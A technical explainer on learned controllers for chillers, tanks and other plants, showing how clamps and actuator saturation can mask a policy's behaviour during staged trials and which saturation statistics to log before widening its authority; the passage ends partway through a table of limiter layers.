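# What time at the clamps reveals about a learned controller before its authority is widened

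## Learned controllers, clamps and staged widening

A learned controller is software that runs industrial equipment by a rule fitted to data or trained in a simulator. Most plants still use rules that engineers write by hand (above a certain load, start a second chiller) or simple feedback loops that they tune, known as PID controllers, which adjust a valve or a fan according to the size, history and trend of the error. A learned controller takes over some of these decisions, usually to save energy or raise output. Operators often hand over the decisions gradually. They put fixed limits, called clamps, on what the controller may command and how fast its commands may change, run the plant that way for a while, and then decide whether to loosen the limits.

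### One command round the loop

A learned controller might run a chiller, the machine that makes cold water for a large building's air conditioning. Every five minutes, sensors report temperatures, flows and which machines are on. The policy, which is the learned rule, turns those measurements into a proposed command, such as chilled water at 49°F. A limiter, in software or hardware, checks the proposal against the clamps and sends an applied command to the chiller, which acts on it. The plant, meaning the whole physical process under control, responds, the sensors measure the response, and the loop starts again.

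Suppose the current setpoint is 44°F, the limiter allows a change of at most 2°F per step, and the policy proposes 49°F. The limiter sends 46°F to the chiller. The excess is the proposed command minus the applied one, here +3°F. The controller is in saturation, meaning that the applied command sits at a clamp because the proposal lies beyond it. If the policy keeps proposing 49°F, the setpoint reaches 48°F on the second step and 49°F on the third. If a second limit caps the setpoint at 46°F, the first step looks the same, but the setpoint stays at 46°F for as long as the policy proposes a higher value.

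The 2-degree limit is a rate clamp and the 46-degree limit is a range clamp. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a real range clamp of 40 to 52°F for the chillers in one building. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), whose controller is a model-based optimiser rather than a learned policy, gives real rate clamps that limit changes in each ten-minute step to 1°C in temperature and 50 kg per second in water flow. The flow limit protects the pipes from pressure surges. The temperature limit protects the heat exchangers from thermal shock and lets the downstream control loops follow without oscillating.

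An operating envelope limits the condition of the plant rather than the command. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated chemical reactor with both kinds of limit. The cooling-water flow must stay between 0 and 10 litres per second, which is a range clamp, and the reaction temperature must stay between 298 and 378 kelvin, which is an envelope. A limiter can guarantee the flow range by simple arithmetic on the command. The temperature also depends on the heat of the reaction and on every earlier command, so keeping it within the envelope takes a prediction, or a fallback for when the prediction fails.

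Both kinds of clamp fit into one line. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 Google paper about the fans and water valves on a server floor, write it as

$$u[t+1]=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u[t]+v)\big),\qquad -\Delta\le v\le\Delta$$

where *u* is a fan speed or valve opening, *u*min and *u*max are the range clamp, *v* is the change at this step and Δ is the rate clamp. While the system was learning how the floor responds, *v* was random. Afterwards an optimiser chose the commands under the same limits.

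In that system, as in Luo and colleagues' buildings, the limits are built into the controller, which searches only among permitted commands. It never outputs 49 when the limit is 46, so there is no excess to log. To find out what such a controller would have selected otherwise, an engineer has to rerun the search without the limits.

### Why operators start narrow

The strongest reason is that a plant's existing controller tends to do much the same thing every day, so a model learns little about anything else from its records. Lazic and colleagues compared a model trained on a week of history from the old PID controllers with one trained on three hours of deliberate random variation inside a safe range. Although the first model had 56 times as much data, the controller built on it held its targets less closely, and its power and water cost about 7% more under comparable conditions. In Luo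 and colleagues' work, the rule-based predecessor had varied some settings so little that the first models made no use of the commands and predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone. Such a model can look accurate on past data and still be useless for choosing commands.

The same applies to the learned controller's own trial, since a controller that runs in a narrow band mostly collects data about that band. This is a decent argument for widening in steps, because each stage supplies data from the edge of the next. Where no history exists to define a safe range, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a conservative range and expanding it gradually.

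Tight clamps also give some protection against violating constraints that nobody has written down. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on commands and 24 on sensor readings, after long discussions with facility managers who had never had to state such things formally. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was wrong, but found it much harder to list all the wrong situations beforehand.

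Clamps can also limit performance, because the best operating point may lie outside them, where the controller can't reach it however much it learns. Staged widening is meant to recover the lost performance in steps, with evidence from each stage justifying the next. A later section discusses how much evidence should be enough.

### Blending instead of clamping

Authority can also pass to a learned controller through a weighted average. Lin and colleagues do this for their batch reactor, which makes its product in separate runs. The conventional partner is iterative learning control, a method that corrects the command sequence from one batch to the next (despite its name, it is an established technique with a process model behind it). The learned policy first trains offline to imitate this partner. Then both compute a cooling-water flow at every step, and the reactor receives

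$$u=\theta\,u_{\mathrm{ILC}}+(1-\theta)\,a,\qquad \theta=\big(1-e^{-1.1\,|a-u_{\mathrm{ILC}}|}\big)\cdot\frac{K-k}{K}$$

Here *a* is the policy's command, *u*ILC is the conventional controller's command, and *k* is the number of the current batch out of a planned *K* = 1,000. The first factor of θ gives the conventional controller more weight when the two commands differ. The second shrinks to zero by the end of training, when the policy has sole control.

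Early in training, when *k* is near zero, a disagreement of *d* litres per second shifts the applied flow away from the conventional command by *d*·e^(−1.1*d*). This shift peaks at about 0.33 litres per second, when *d* is about 0.9. The blend therefore works like a clamp of a third of a litre per second around the conventional controller, except that past that peak, larger disagreements move the flow less. A disagreement of 5 litres per second moves it by only 0.02. Halfway through the schedule, the same disagreement moves it by 2.5.

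The formula does not account for how previous batches turned out, so the second factor falls as the batch count rises whether the policy has done well or badly. Lin and colleagues include it so that the policy does not rely on its partner indefinitely, which is a sensible aim for training in a simulator. For a real plant, it amounts to widening the policy's authority on a schedule set in advance.

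The two methods also produce different records. With clamps, the plant receives the policy's exact command whenever that command falls within the limits, and engineers can observe the result. With a blend, almost every command applied before the end of the schedule is a mixture that matches neither controller's output. But blending also provides some data on large moves, in diluted form, that a fixed clamp would rule out.

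### Google's data centres since 2018

In the best-known industrial case, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system in 2016 that recommended cooling settings, which human operators checked and entered. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Jim Gao, who led the work and now sells similar systems through the company Phaidra, recalls savings of about 40% from that pilot. He adds that the system kept to the operators' existing constraints, including how quickly a chiller may switch on and off. Operators grew tired of typing in the recommendations, and the team moved to direct control.

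*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's system for cooling its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picked the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The local control system then checked the chosen commands against its own constraints, and operators could return to the old rules at any time. Google deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating regime, accepting smaller savings for more safety. The improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline still grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao wrote that the boundaries would be "expanded as the technology matures".

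The drop from 40% to 30% doesn't show the effect of the narrow regime, because the pilot covered a couple of data centres and the later figure is an average over a different set. The rise from 12% to 30% doesn't show the effect of widening either, because Gamble and Gao credit it to more training data and don't give the numerical limits or say whether they changed during those nine months.

Google seems never to have published whether it kept the promise. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, told Fortune (2025) that the systems monitoring heat in its data centres "are all governed by our AI platform", which suggests broad use but gives no information about limits. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google's current page on data-centre efficiency, reports that in 2025 the fleet used 9% more energy than its computing equipment alone, but does not mention the cooling controller. The type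 of controller is also in some dispute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the case as confirmed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. This matters little here, because the predictions came from networks fitted to plant data either way.

The closest thing to a published account of widening is the follow-up by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, outside Google's data centres. Luo and colleagues adapted the algorithm to the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building, where it used about 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's rules. During the trials they found several times that they had constrained it too tightly. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted command, so control went back to Trane's rules. The team found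 other cases only by comparing decisions, which showed that Trane's rules had taken actions the learned controller would have chosen but was forbidden to take. The team and Trane then relaxed the constraints.

Each step of that widening had a fairly reassuring reason, because the plant had already run under those commands. But Luo and colleagues do not report performance before and after each change. They say the trials were too short and conditions too variable to assess any single adjustment. Savings grew over time, and they list better models, software fixes and autumn weather as possible causes.

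### A heating network in 2026

More recent work shows that live trials are still nearly as hard to judge as before. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two gas-fired units that make both heat and electricity, a boiler, and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge. Every three minutes the policy picks one of three settings for each of the four, which gives it 81 possible combinations. Its choices overwrite those of the rule-based supervisor, while the older low-level controls still run the pumps and valves. A separate rule keeps each heat-and-power unit on for at least three hours once started. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its allowed range (45 to 85°C during production),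 the rule-based controller takes over until the temperature recovers.

The policy was trained in a simulator calibrated to the plant and did well there, but on the real network it did worse than the rules on four of the five measures.

| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation: learned | Real plant, 3 days: rules | Real plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
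| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run of heat-and-power units (hours; longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The right-hand half of this table needs some caution, because Lademann and colleagues held heat demand and operating mode the same for both controllers but could not give them the same starting state. In a network built around heat storage, a three-day run that begins with warmer tanks has an advantage. The researchers use normalised measures to reduce the problem, but the rule-based controller's efficiency still differs by five points between the simulation and the real plant, about twice the gap between the two controllers in either setting. The temperature shortfall is harder to attribute to chance, even with only one short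 run per controller, since the rule-based controller scored 1.1 in both settings while the learned controller went from 0.9 to 3.5.

Luo and colleagues had better conditions for a comparison, though few plants will allow such an extensive trial. They had three months at each site, switched between the controllers daily, discarded the first two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and load.

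Lademann and colleagues score the learned controller over the whole run, including any time the fallback is in control, so the score measures the policy and its safeguards together. The same is true of a clamped trial at every step where the limiter alters a command, and if the clamps are tight enough, the limiter may be doing most of the controlling. Better statistics would not remove this complication. In the chiller example, the policy commanded 49°F, but the plant only ever received 46°F. The operators now have a good record of the plant at 46°F and have to decide whether to let the policy use 49°F.

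## When the limiter becomes the effective controller

Suppose the building in the chiller example warms slightly and the policy lowers its proposal from 49°F to 48°F. With a range clamp at 46°F, the chiller receives 46°F both times. The sensors detected the change and the policy reacted sensibly, but the limiter kept that reaction from reaching the chiller. During saturation, a small change in the measurement doesn't change the applied command. The policy determines only which limit applies, in this case the upper one, because it is pushing for warmer water.

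In the standard control textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) write that at an actuator's limit "the feedback loop is broken and the system runs in open loop". The command reaching the plant no longer depends on how the plant responds. If a fault caused a runaway command, stuck at an extreme value, the plant would receive the same constant input (a later section covers runaway commands that NASA simulated on an F-15).

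A controller can lose feedback separately on each actuator that reaches its limit. Abhijeet and Chakravorty (2026) prove this for an optimised controller rather than a learned one in *Safe Optimal Control using Log Barrier Constrained iLQR*. Their method computes a planned sequence of commands, plus feedback gains that correct the commands when the plant deviates from the plan. When an actuator's planned command is at its limit, all the gains for that actuator are zero, so it follows the plan whatever the sensors read. A plant can therefore lose feedback on one valve while the policy still regulates it through the others.

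A controller with memory can also stay saturated for longer than it should. In a simulation from Åström and Murray's textbook, a car on cruise control meets a hill so steep that the throttle reaches its limit. The controller keeps adding up the speed error, and when the car is back at its target speed, the accumulated total still holds the throttle wide open, so the car overshoots. A learned controller that stores its past commands could have similar trouble if it records what it proposed rather than what the plant received. For controllers with an internal model, the textbook's remedy is to feed that model the applied command.

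### An unstable policy with a clean record

A clamp can make a policy that cannot control the plant at all look acceptable. Take a tank whose level deviates from its target by *x*, and a command *u* that adds to the deviation at each step:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)+u(t),\qquad u(t)=-3\,x(t)$$

An alarm sounds if *x* leaves the band ±1. The policy commands −3*x*, which is in the right direction but three times the −*x* needed to remove the deviation in one step. Substituting the policy into the plant gives *x*(*t*+1) = −2*x*(*t*), so the deviation changes sign and doubles at every step. From a start of 0.01, it reaches 0.64 at step 6 and −1.28 at step 7, which sets off the alarm.

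With *u* clamped to ±0.2, the first three steps are unchanged because the proposals are small. At a deviation of −0.08, the policy proposes +0.24, the limiter sends 0.2, and the deviation becomes 0.12. The policy then proposes −0.36, the limiter sends −0.2, and the deviation returns to −0.08. The deviation alternates between these two values forever, with the controller saturated at every step and no alarm sounding.

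The same reasoning gives a bound for any clamp *c*:

- If |*x*| is at most *c*/3, the proposal fits within the clamp and the deviation doubles, to 2*c*/3 at most.
- If |*x*| is between *c*/3 and *c*, the limiter applies a push of exactly *c*, which carries the deviation through zero to a size of *c* − |*x*|. This is less than 2*c*/3.
- If |*x*| is above *c*, each step reduces it by *c* until it falls into one of the other two ranges.

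The deviation therefore ends up no larger than two thirds of the clamp *c*, or 0.133 when *c* is 0.2. Once the deviation's size is between *c*/3 and 2*c*/3, it alternates permanently.

| Clamp on *u* | Final alternation from a start of 0.01 | Largest possible (2*c*/3) | Alarm at ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | −0.08 and 0.12 | 0.133 | No |
| ±0.5 | −0.32 and 0.18 | 0.333 | No |
| ±1 | −0.36 and 0.64 | 0.667 | No |
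| ±3 | −1.28 and 1.72 | 2 | Yes, at step 7 |
| None | Doubles at every step | No bound | Yes, at step 7 |

If an operator widens the clamp from ±0.2 to ±0.5 to ±1, a policy that can't hold the tank steady still produces three clean trials in a row. The swings grow roughly in proportion to the clamp, which would warn an operator who plotted them. At ±3, the limiter has no effect until the deviation has passed 1, so the alarm sounds exactly when it would have without a clamp.

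Once the alternation has started, a policy with a gain of 30 or a simple switch that pushes 0.2 in the direction opposite the deviation would produce the same applied commands as this policy. Only the proposed commands would differ, and they are lost unless somebody logs them.

Control engineers sometimes install such a switch on purpose. Åström and Murray describe how many commercial PID controllers use one to tune themselves. The switch briefly replaces the controller, the plant starts to oscillate, and the relative size of the command and the response gives the plant's critical gain, the gain at which an oscillation neither grows nor dies out. The test measures the plant, and a fully saturated trial does much the same. In the tank, the command swings 0.2 each way and the deviation swings 0.1 each way about its midpoint, so the ratio is 2, which is the critical gain. An engineer who knew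 that the policy's gain was 3 could work out from the clean trial that the policy would fail without the clamp.

### How a clamp turns down the gain

The describing function extends this calculation to smooth oscillations. Feed the limiter a sine wave of amplitude *A*, and the output is a sine wave with its tops cut off. Keep only the part of the output at the original frequency and divide its amplitude by *A*. The result is the limiter's effective gain, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010) derives for a range clamp at ±*c*:

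$$N(A)=\begin{cases}1, & A\le c\\[4pt] \dfrac{2}{\pi}\left[\arcsin\dfrac{c}{A}+\dfrac{c}{A}\sqrt{1-\left(\dfrac{c}{A}\right)^2}\,\right], & A>c\end{cases}$$

The gain is 1 while the proposals fit within the clamp, about 0.61 when they are twice as large as the clamp, and about 0.13 when they are ten times as large. The method is approximate and works when the plant smooths out the higher-frequency components of the clipped wave, as slow plants tend to do.

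A lower gain can turn an unstable loop into a steady oscillation. In one example from a lecture at LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, the plant's lag at one frequency turns each correction into a push in the wrong direction, and a disturbance comes back 1.8 times as large. Without a limiter, the oscillation would keep growing. With one, it grows until the limiter's effective gain has fallen to 1/1.8, or about 0.56, which happens when the proposals are about 2.2 times the limit. Any further growth lowers the gain, so the oscillation shrinks back, and any shrinkage raises the gain, so it grows again. If the plant gain were less than half as large, the loop would be stable without the limiter, and the limiter would produce no oscillation. The lecture also works through a similar loop in which the disturbance doubles and the effective gain settles at 0.5.

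The ratio of 2.2 does not depend on the size of the clamp, so halving the clamp halves the oscillation. A tight enough clamp can make the oscillation too small to distinguish from sensor noise, even though the policy is just as unsuitable as before.

Some physical evidence supports such predictions. *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control* (2025) applies the describing function to a hand-guided robot whose controller is not learned. The calculation predicts a persistent oscillation when the robot's virtual mass and damping are low enough. In the experiment, the oscillation appeared when both were set low but not when both were three times as high.

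In *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following*, Li and Zhou (2025) simulate an automated truck, again without a learned controller. The truck can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, and it follows a car whose speed oscillates with accelerations three times as strong. An analysis that ignores the truck's limits predicts that it will amplify slow oscillations and pass them on to the traffic behind. With the limits included, the truck doesn't amplify oscillations at any frequency they examined, because it is always at a limit. Li and Zhou rightly conclude that the simpler analysis misjudges the truck, because a truck's limits are permanent. But when operators intend to relax a controller's limits, the simpler analysis describes how the controller will behave afterwards.

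### Plants that need high gain

The tank is forgiving because its level stays put when nobody acts. Some plants run away if left alone, such as a chemical reactor in which heat speeds up a reaction that gives off more heat. For these, turning down the gain can be dangerous. Suppose the deviation grows by half at each step:

$$x(t+1)=1.5\,x(t)+u(t),\qquad u(t)=-1.5\,x(t)$$

This is a good policy because, without a clamp, it removes any deviation in one step. With *u* clamped to ±0.2, it still recovers from a deviation of 0.3. But at 0.5 the plant adds 0.25 per step and the policy can remove only 0.2, so the deviation grows and passes 1 at the fifth step. No policy could do better behind that clamp. Widening the clamp to ±1 would have prevented the alarm, so the failed trial is weak evidence against the policy.

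Stein (2003), in *Respect the unstable*, discusses what can happen when an unstable plant's input is limited, and notes that inadequate control systems for unstable plants have led to deaths. The same problem arises with learned controllers. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) trains a small network to imitate a predictive controller on a simulated plant with commands limited to ±1. No controller could stabilise that plant from every starting point under those limits, so the paper estimates the region from which the network can recover.

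Tight clamps can therefore make a bad policy look good if the plant is stable or merely drifts, and can make a good policy fail if the plant is unstable. An operator should know which kind of plant it is before drawing conclusions from a clamped trial.

### Rate clamps add delay

A rate clamp weakens the command and also makes it late. Suppose the proposals follow a sine wave, and the clamp allows at most half of the fastest change they call for. The applied command then becomes a triangular wave that always climbs or falls at the permitted rate. When the proposal turns round, the applied command keeps climbing until the two meet. With *r* as the permitted rate divided by the peak requested rate, the lag is

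$$\varphi=\arccos\!\left(\frac{\pi r}{2}\right)\qquad\text{for } r \text{ below about } 0.54$$

The lag is 38° at *r* = 0.5, 67° at *r* = 0.25, and close to 90° for very tight clamps. The effective gain is 4*r*/π, which is 0.64 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.32 at *r* = 0.25.

On the tank, a rate clamp can make a good policy perform badly. With *u* = −0.5*x* and no clamp, the deviation halves at every step and never overshoots. If *u* starts at zero and can change by only 0.05 per step, a deviation that starts at *x* = 1 falls to 0.05 after six steps. The policy's output is then −0.025, but *u* can't change that quickly, so the limiter still applies −0.15. The level overshoots to −0.25 before it settles.

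Most of the practical experience comes from aircraft, where the controllers are not learned and a human pilot is often part of the loop. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, treat hardware and software rate limits as a chief factor in oscillations between pilot and aircraft. *Handling actuator magnitude and rate saturation in uncertain over-actuated systems* (2020) describes the lag from a rate limit as similar to a time delay. The Swedish Gripen fighter is aerodynamically unstable, and engineers put software rate limiters on its servo commands to keep the hydraulics from reaching their own limits. According to Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, flight control systems for unstable aircraft typically leave a margin of 45° of lag, and a saturated rate limiter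 drastically reduces it. By the formula above, the limiter's lag alone reaches 45° when the limiter permits only about 45% of the peak requested rate.

Chillers and heat stores respond far more slowly than fighter jets, so a rate clamp on them may never matter. That depends on how fast the policy's commands change compared with the rate the clamp allows.

### Policies trained against a limit

Reinforcement learning tends to produce policies that often issue commands at their limits. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained policies on simulated tasks such as making a robot walk. Policies that could choose any command within the limits often chose the extremes, and policies restricted to the two extremes performed about as well on most tasks.

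If the reward depends only on the plant's state and the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the value of a command changes linearly between its limits, so the best choice is almost always at one of them. A penalty on the square of the command generally moves the best choice somewhere between the limits. On a task that did penalise effort, swinging up a pole and balancing it, the trained policy used extreme commands for the swing and commands near zero for the balancing. Heavy saturation may therefore mean that the loop is unstable, or that the policy has found the best way to operate within its limits.

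In the second case, the controller can still contribute by choosing which way to push, as a thermostat does. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) studies a common training algorithm on a task that requires switching between extremes. With the ordinary version, the 95th-percentile command was already about 97% of the limit, and the difficulty was in knowing when to switch. A clamped trial tests this timing, but good timing at one limit may be bad at another, because a stronger push needs less time to do the same work.

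Operating near the limits can also stall a policy that is still learning. Many such policies end in a tanh function, which squashes the output to fit the limits and is nearly flat close to them. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports that, in a flight controller that adapts as it flies, the training signal shrinks to a thousandth or less when the output is in the flat part. Learning almost stops, and the policy continues to make aggressive moves in response to small errors. Operators may therefore see little of the improvement they expect during the trial.

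When the limit is built into the policy, how engineers widen it also matters. Suppose the tank's policy is *u* = −0.2 tanh(5*x*). Near the target this is almost *u* = −*x*, and the level settles smoothly. If the engineers widen the limit to ±1 by replacing the 0.2 with 1, the policy near the target becomes almost *u* = −5*x*, and the level ends up swinging permanently by about 0.49 each way. Rescaling the output makes every command five times as large, so the old trial recorded a different policy. Relaxing a separate limiter would leave small commands unchanged.

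Proofs of stability have a similar weakness. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review, points out that a proof for a controller without limits no longer holds once a limiter clips its commands. It recommends that every guarantee specify the limits on size and rate, how long saturation may last, and whether the guarantee covers the computed or the applied command. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) avoids this problem by building the limit into the learned controller before proving stability. That is the better approach, but the proof covers only the limits it assumes, so widening them requires a new proof.

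### States the trial never reaches

A policy can also pass a clamped trial without making a bad proposal, because the clamp keeps the plant out of the states in which the policy would make one. Warmer chilled water removes less moisture from the air. Suppose indoor humidity in the chiller's building starts to climb only when the water is above 47°F. With the setpoint capped at 46°F, the policy never encounters rising humidity. The trial doesn't show whether, at 49°F, the policy would back off in time or propose 51°F because it was never trained to back off.

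The clamp limits how much of the plant's range a trial can explore. In a plant that returns to rest by itself, such as *x*(*t*+1) = 0.9*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), a command held at the clamp *c* eventually moves the deviation to 10*c* and no further, so doubling the clamp doubles the range. If a linear plant has four independent state variables and starts from rest, doubling all its clamps doubles the range in every dimension and makes the reachable region 16 times as large. Without outside disturbances, a trial at the original clamps could have covered at most a sixteenth of that region. In practice it will have covered far less, because a plant under routine control, like the server floor in Lazic and colleagues' historical data, keeps returning to the same few conditions.

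Tight clamps don't always keep a plant close to its target, however. If a leak adds 0.3 to the tank's deviation at every step and the clamp is ±0.2, even the best policy lets the deviation grow by 0.1 per step. An unclamped policy of *u* = −*x* would have held it at 0.3. The clamped trial therefore includes large deviations, and a log of the proposals would show how the policy responded to them. But there would be no record of how the plant would have behaved if those proposals had been applied in full.

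The two ways of being misled therefore have different remedies. The unstable tank policy makes bad proposals throughout its trial, so logging them is enough to expose it. No such log exists for the chiller policy, because the humidity never rose during its trial. Engineers can feed the policy invented measurements and record its proposals without touching the plant, but they still need a simulator or a wider trial to learn what those proposals would do.

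### When the policy is already doing the regulating

These concerns don't apply when saturation is rare and the policy is visibly controlling the plant. If the policy never saturated, every applied command was its own. A wider clamp would then have produced exactly the same trial under the same conditions, provided the limiter is separate from the policy and engineers leave the policy unchanged when they relax it. With *u* = −0.5*x* and a range clamp of ±0.2, the tank stays out of saturation for any deviation up to 0.4. If disturbances regularly push the level to 0.3 and the policy brings it back, the record is good evidence about how the policy handles disturbances of that size, but not larger ones. How long a clean trial must be before operators can rely on it is a statistical question for a later section.

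A policy can stay within its clamps merely because it has nothing to do. The weather may be mild, or older control loops may absorb disturbances before the policy has to act. A useful check is whether the applied command changes when the measurements change, and whether the plant then returns towards its target.

Limits elsewhere in the system can also provide control that the policy is supposed to provide. *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is far from process industry, uses learned controllers to reduce public fear in a simulated disaster. Each command sat at a limit on only one of 17 steps, so the limits on commands made a negligible difference. But the simulation also kept its fear variable from falling below zero, and that limit, which a count of saturated commands would miss, was active on 58.8% of the steps.

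The timing of saturation matters as well as its frequency. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) compares a partly learned controller with conventional ones on a rig that steers by redirecting thrust. The learned controller stayed within the actuator limits throughout, while a conventional PID controller was in saturation for 8.7 seconds, or 14.5% of the run. The PID controller saturated, and so lost its feedback, mostly during sudden changes and reversals of direction, when the rig most needed correcting.

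## Measuring how often, how long and how hard the controller hits its clamps

Reports of saturation often give a single percentage, such as 14.5% of the run for the PID controller on the thrust rig. An operator who has to decide whether to loosen the clamps needs several other figures too, and they all come from the same log. With *p* for the proposed command and *u* for the applied command at step *t*,

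$$e_t=p_t-u_t,\qquad s_t=\begin{cases}1,&|e_t|>\varepsilon\\0,&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *e* is the excess, *s* is 1 on saturated steps, and ε is a small tolerance that keeps rounding errors from counting. Over *N* steps and *M* shifts, the main measures are

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}s_t,\qquad R=\sum_{t=1}^{N}s_t\,(1-s_{t-1}),\qquad L=\frac{NF}{R}$$

$$C=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \max_{t\in\text{shift }j}s_t,\qquad \bar e=\frac{\sum_t s_t\,|e_t|}{\sum_t s_t},\qquad e_{\max}=\max_t|e_t|$$

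- *F* is the fraction of time saturated.
- *R* is the number of saturated runs, meaning unbroken stretches of saturated steps (with *s* = 0 before the trial), and *L* is their mean length in steps.
- *C* is the share of shifts with any clamp contact.
- *ē* is the mean size of the excess while the controller is saturated, and *e*max is the peak.

These formulas drop the sign of the excess, which a later section takes up.

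In the chiller example, the 2°F rate clamp alone gives an excess of +3°F, then +1°F, then zero, a run of two steps. With the 46°F range clamp, the excess stays at +3°F for as long as the policy proposes 49°F. The peak excess is the same in both cases, but the rate clamp delays the command by two steps, while the range clamp blocks it. So each type of clamp needs separate measures.

The clamp measurements also need to be separate for each actuator. If one valve out of four is saturated all the time, the pooled figure is 25%, the same as if all four were saturated a quarter of the time. It also helps to start a new run whenever the active limit changes. The unstable tank policy hits opposite limits on alternate steps, so this method gives runs of a single step and makes the oscillation obvious, whereas ignoring which limit is active would merge them into one unbroken run.

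The simulated disaster in *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason to break the figures down. The commands were at a limit on only one step, the first, before the controllers had learned anything. That limit was zero, and the controllers' output was presumably zero anyway. If so, the limiter clipped nothing, and the step does not count as saturation under the definition above.

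### What 20% can mean

A controller saturated for 20% of the day might stay at its clamp for 12 minutes of every hour, or for a single block of 4.8 hours.

| | 12 minutes in every hour | One block of 4.8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of time saturated | 20% | 20% |
| Runs per day | 24 | 1 |
| Mean run length | 12 minutes | 288 minutes |
| Eight-hour shifts with clamp contact | 3 of 3 | 1 or 2 of 3 |
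| How far the plant settles during a run | 18% | 99% |

The last row assumes a simple plant with a time constant τ of one hour. When the command is constant for a time *T*, the plant covers a fraction 1 − e^(−*T*/τ) of the distance to its new resting point. During the long block, the plant settles almost completely at the state the clamped command produces, and the policy can't correct it. After a 12-minute run, the policy has 48 minutes to make corrections before the next one. The long block is the more serious case here, even though it has the lower share of shifts with contact.

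A plant with a ten-hour time constant would cover only 38% of the distance even in the long block, so run lengths mean little until they are compared with the plant's response time.

The size of the excess matters as well. Suppose the proposals follow a sine wave of amplitude *A* around zero and the range clamp is ±*c*. The fraction of time saturated then fixes how far the peaks exceed the clamp:

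$$\frac{A}{c}=\frac{1}{\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}(1-F)\big)}$$

At 20% saturation, the peaks are only 5% above the clamp, and the limiter lowers the effective gain by about 1%, according to the describing function in the previous section. At 50%, the peaks are 1.4 times the clamp and the effective gain is 0.82. At 90%, they are 6.4 times the clamp and the gain is 0.20. A figure of 20% can therefore describe a limiter that has almost no effect or a plant that gets no feedback from the policy for most of an afternoon.

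### Why the samples add up to less than they seem

A log with one sample per minute contains 288 saturated samples a day in either pattern. These amount to fewer than 288 independent pieces of evidence, because a controller that is saturated at 14:00 will probably still be saturated at 14:01, when the weather and the plant have hardly changed.

A simple model, a two-state Markov chain, gives a rough correction. It assumes that the chance of being saturated in the next minute depends only on whether the controller is saturated now. The correlation between neighbouring samples, ρ, and the effective number of independent samples are then

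$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{L(1-F)},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}\approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If runs occur at random with a mean length of 12 minutes, the day's 1,440 samples carry as much information about *F* as about 79 independent ones, and the standard error of the 20% figure is 4.5 percentage points. If the mean length is 288 minutes, they carry as much as about three, and the standard error is 23 points. Treating every sample as independent would give 1.1 points. Sampling every second instead of every minute makes the log 60 times as long but adds almost no information about *F*.

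Akande (2008), in *Bayesian Methods for Control Performance Monitoring*, applies run lengths and Markov chains to conventional process controllers and tests them on a system of tanks, including with a leak. Akande also calculates mean first-passage times, the average wait before a process enters a given state. In a clamped trial, that state could be the next clamp contact. Repeated clamp measurements, like points on a learning curve, may not be independent. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* does not treat 101 successive evaluations of one driving policy as 101 independent trials, because neighbouring evaluations are correlated.

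Counting shifts instead of minutes removes much of the correlation between observations, though a heatwave can still put the controller at its clamp on ten shifts in a row. A later section uses shifts without contact to set an upper bound on the contact rate.

### Logging every layer that clips

A command often passes through several limits on its way to the plant, as it did in Google's data centres. A chiller might have this chain:

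| Layer | Command in | Command out | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller's own software | 49°F | 48°F | +1°F |
| Limiter for the clamped trial | 48°F | 46°F | +2°F |
| Chiller's built-in controller | 46°F | 45°F | +1°F |

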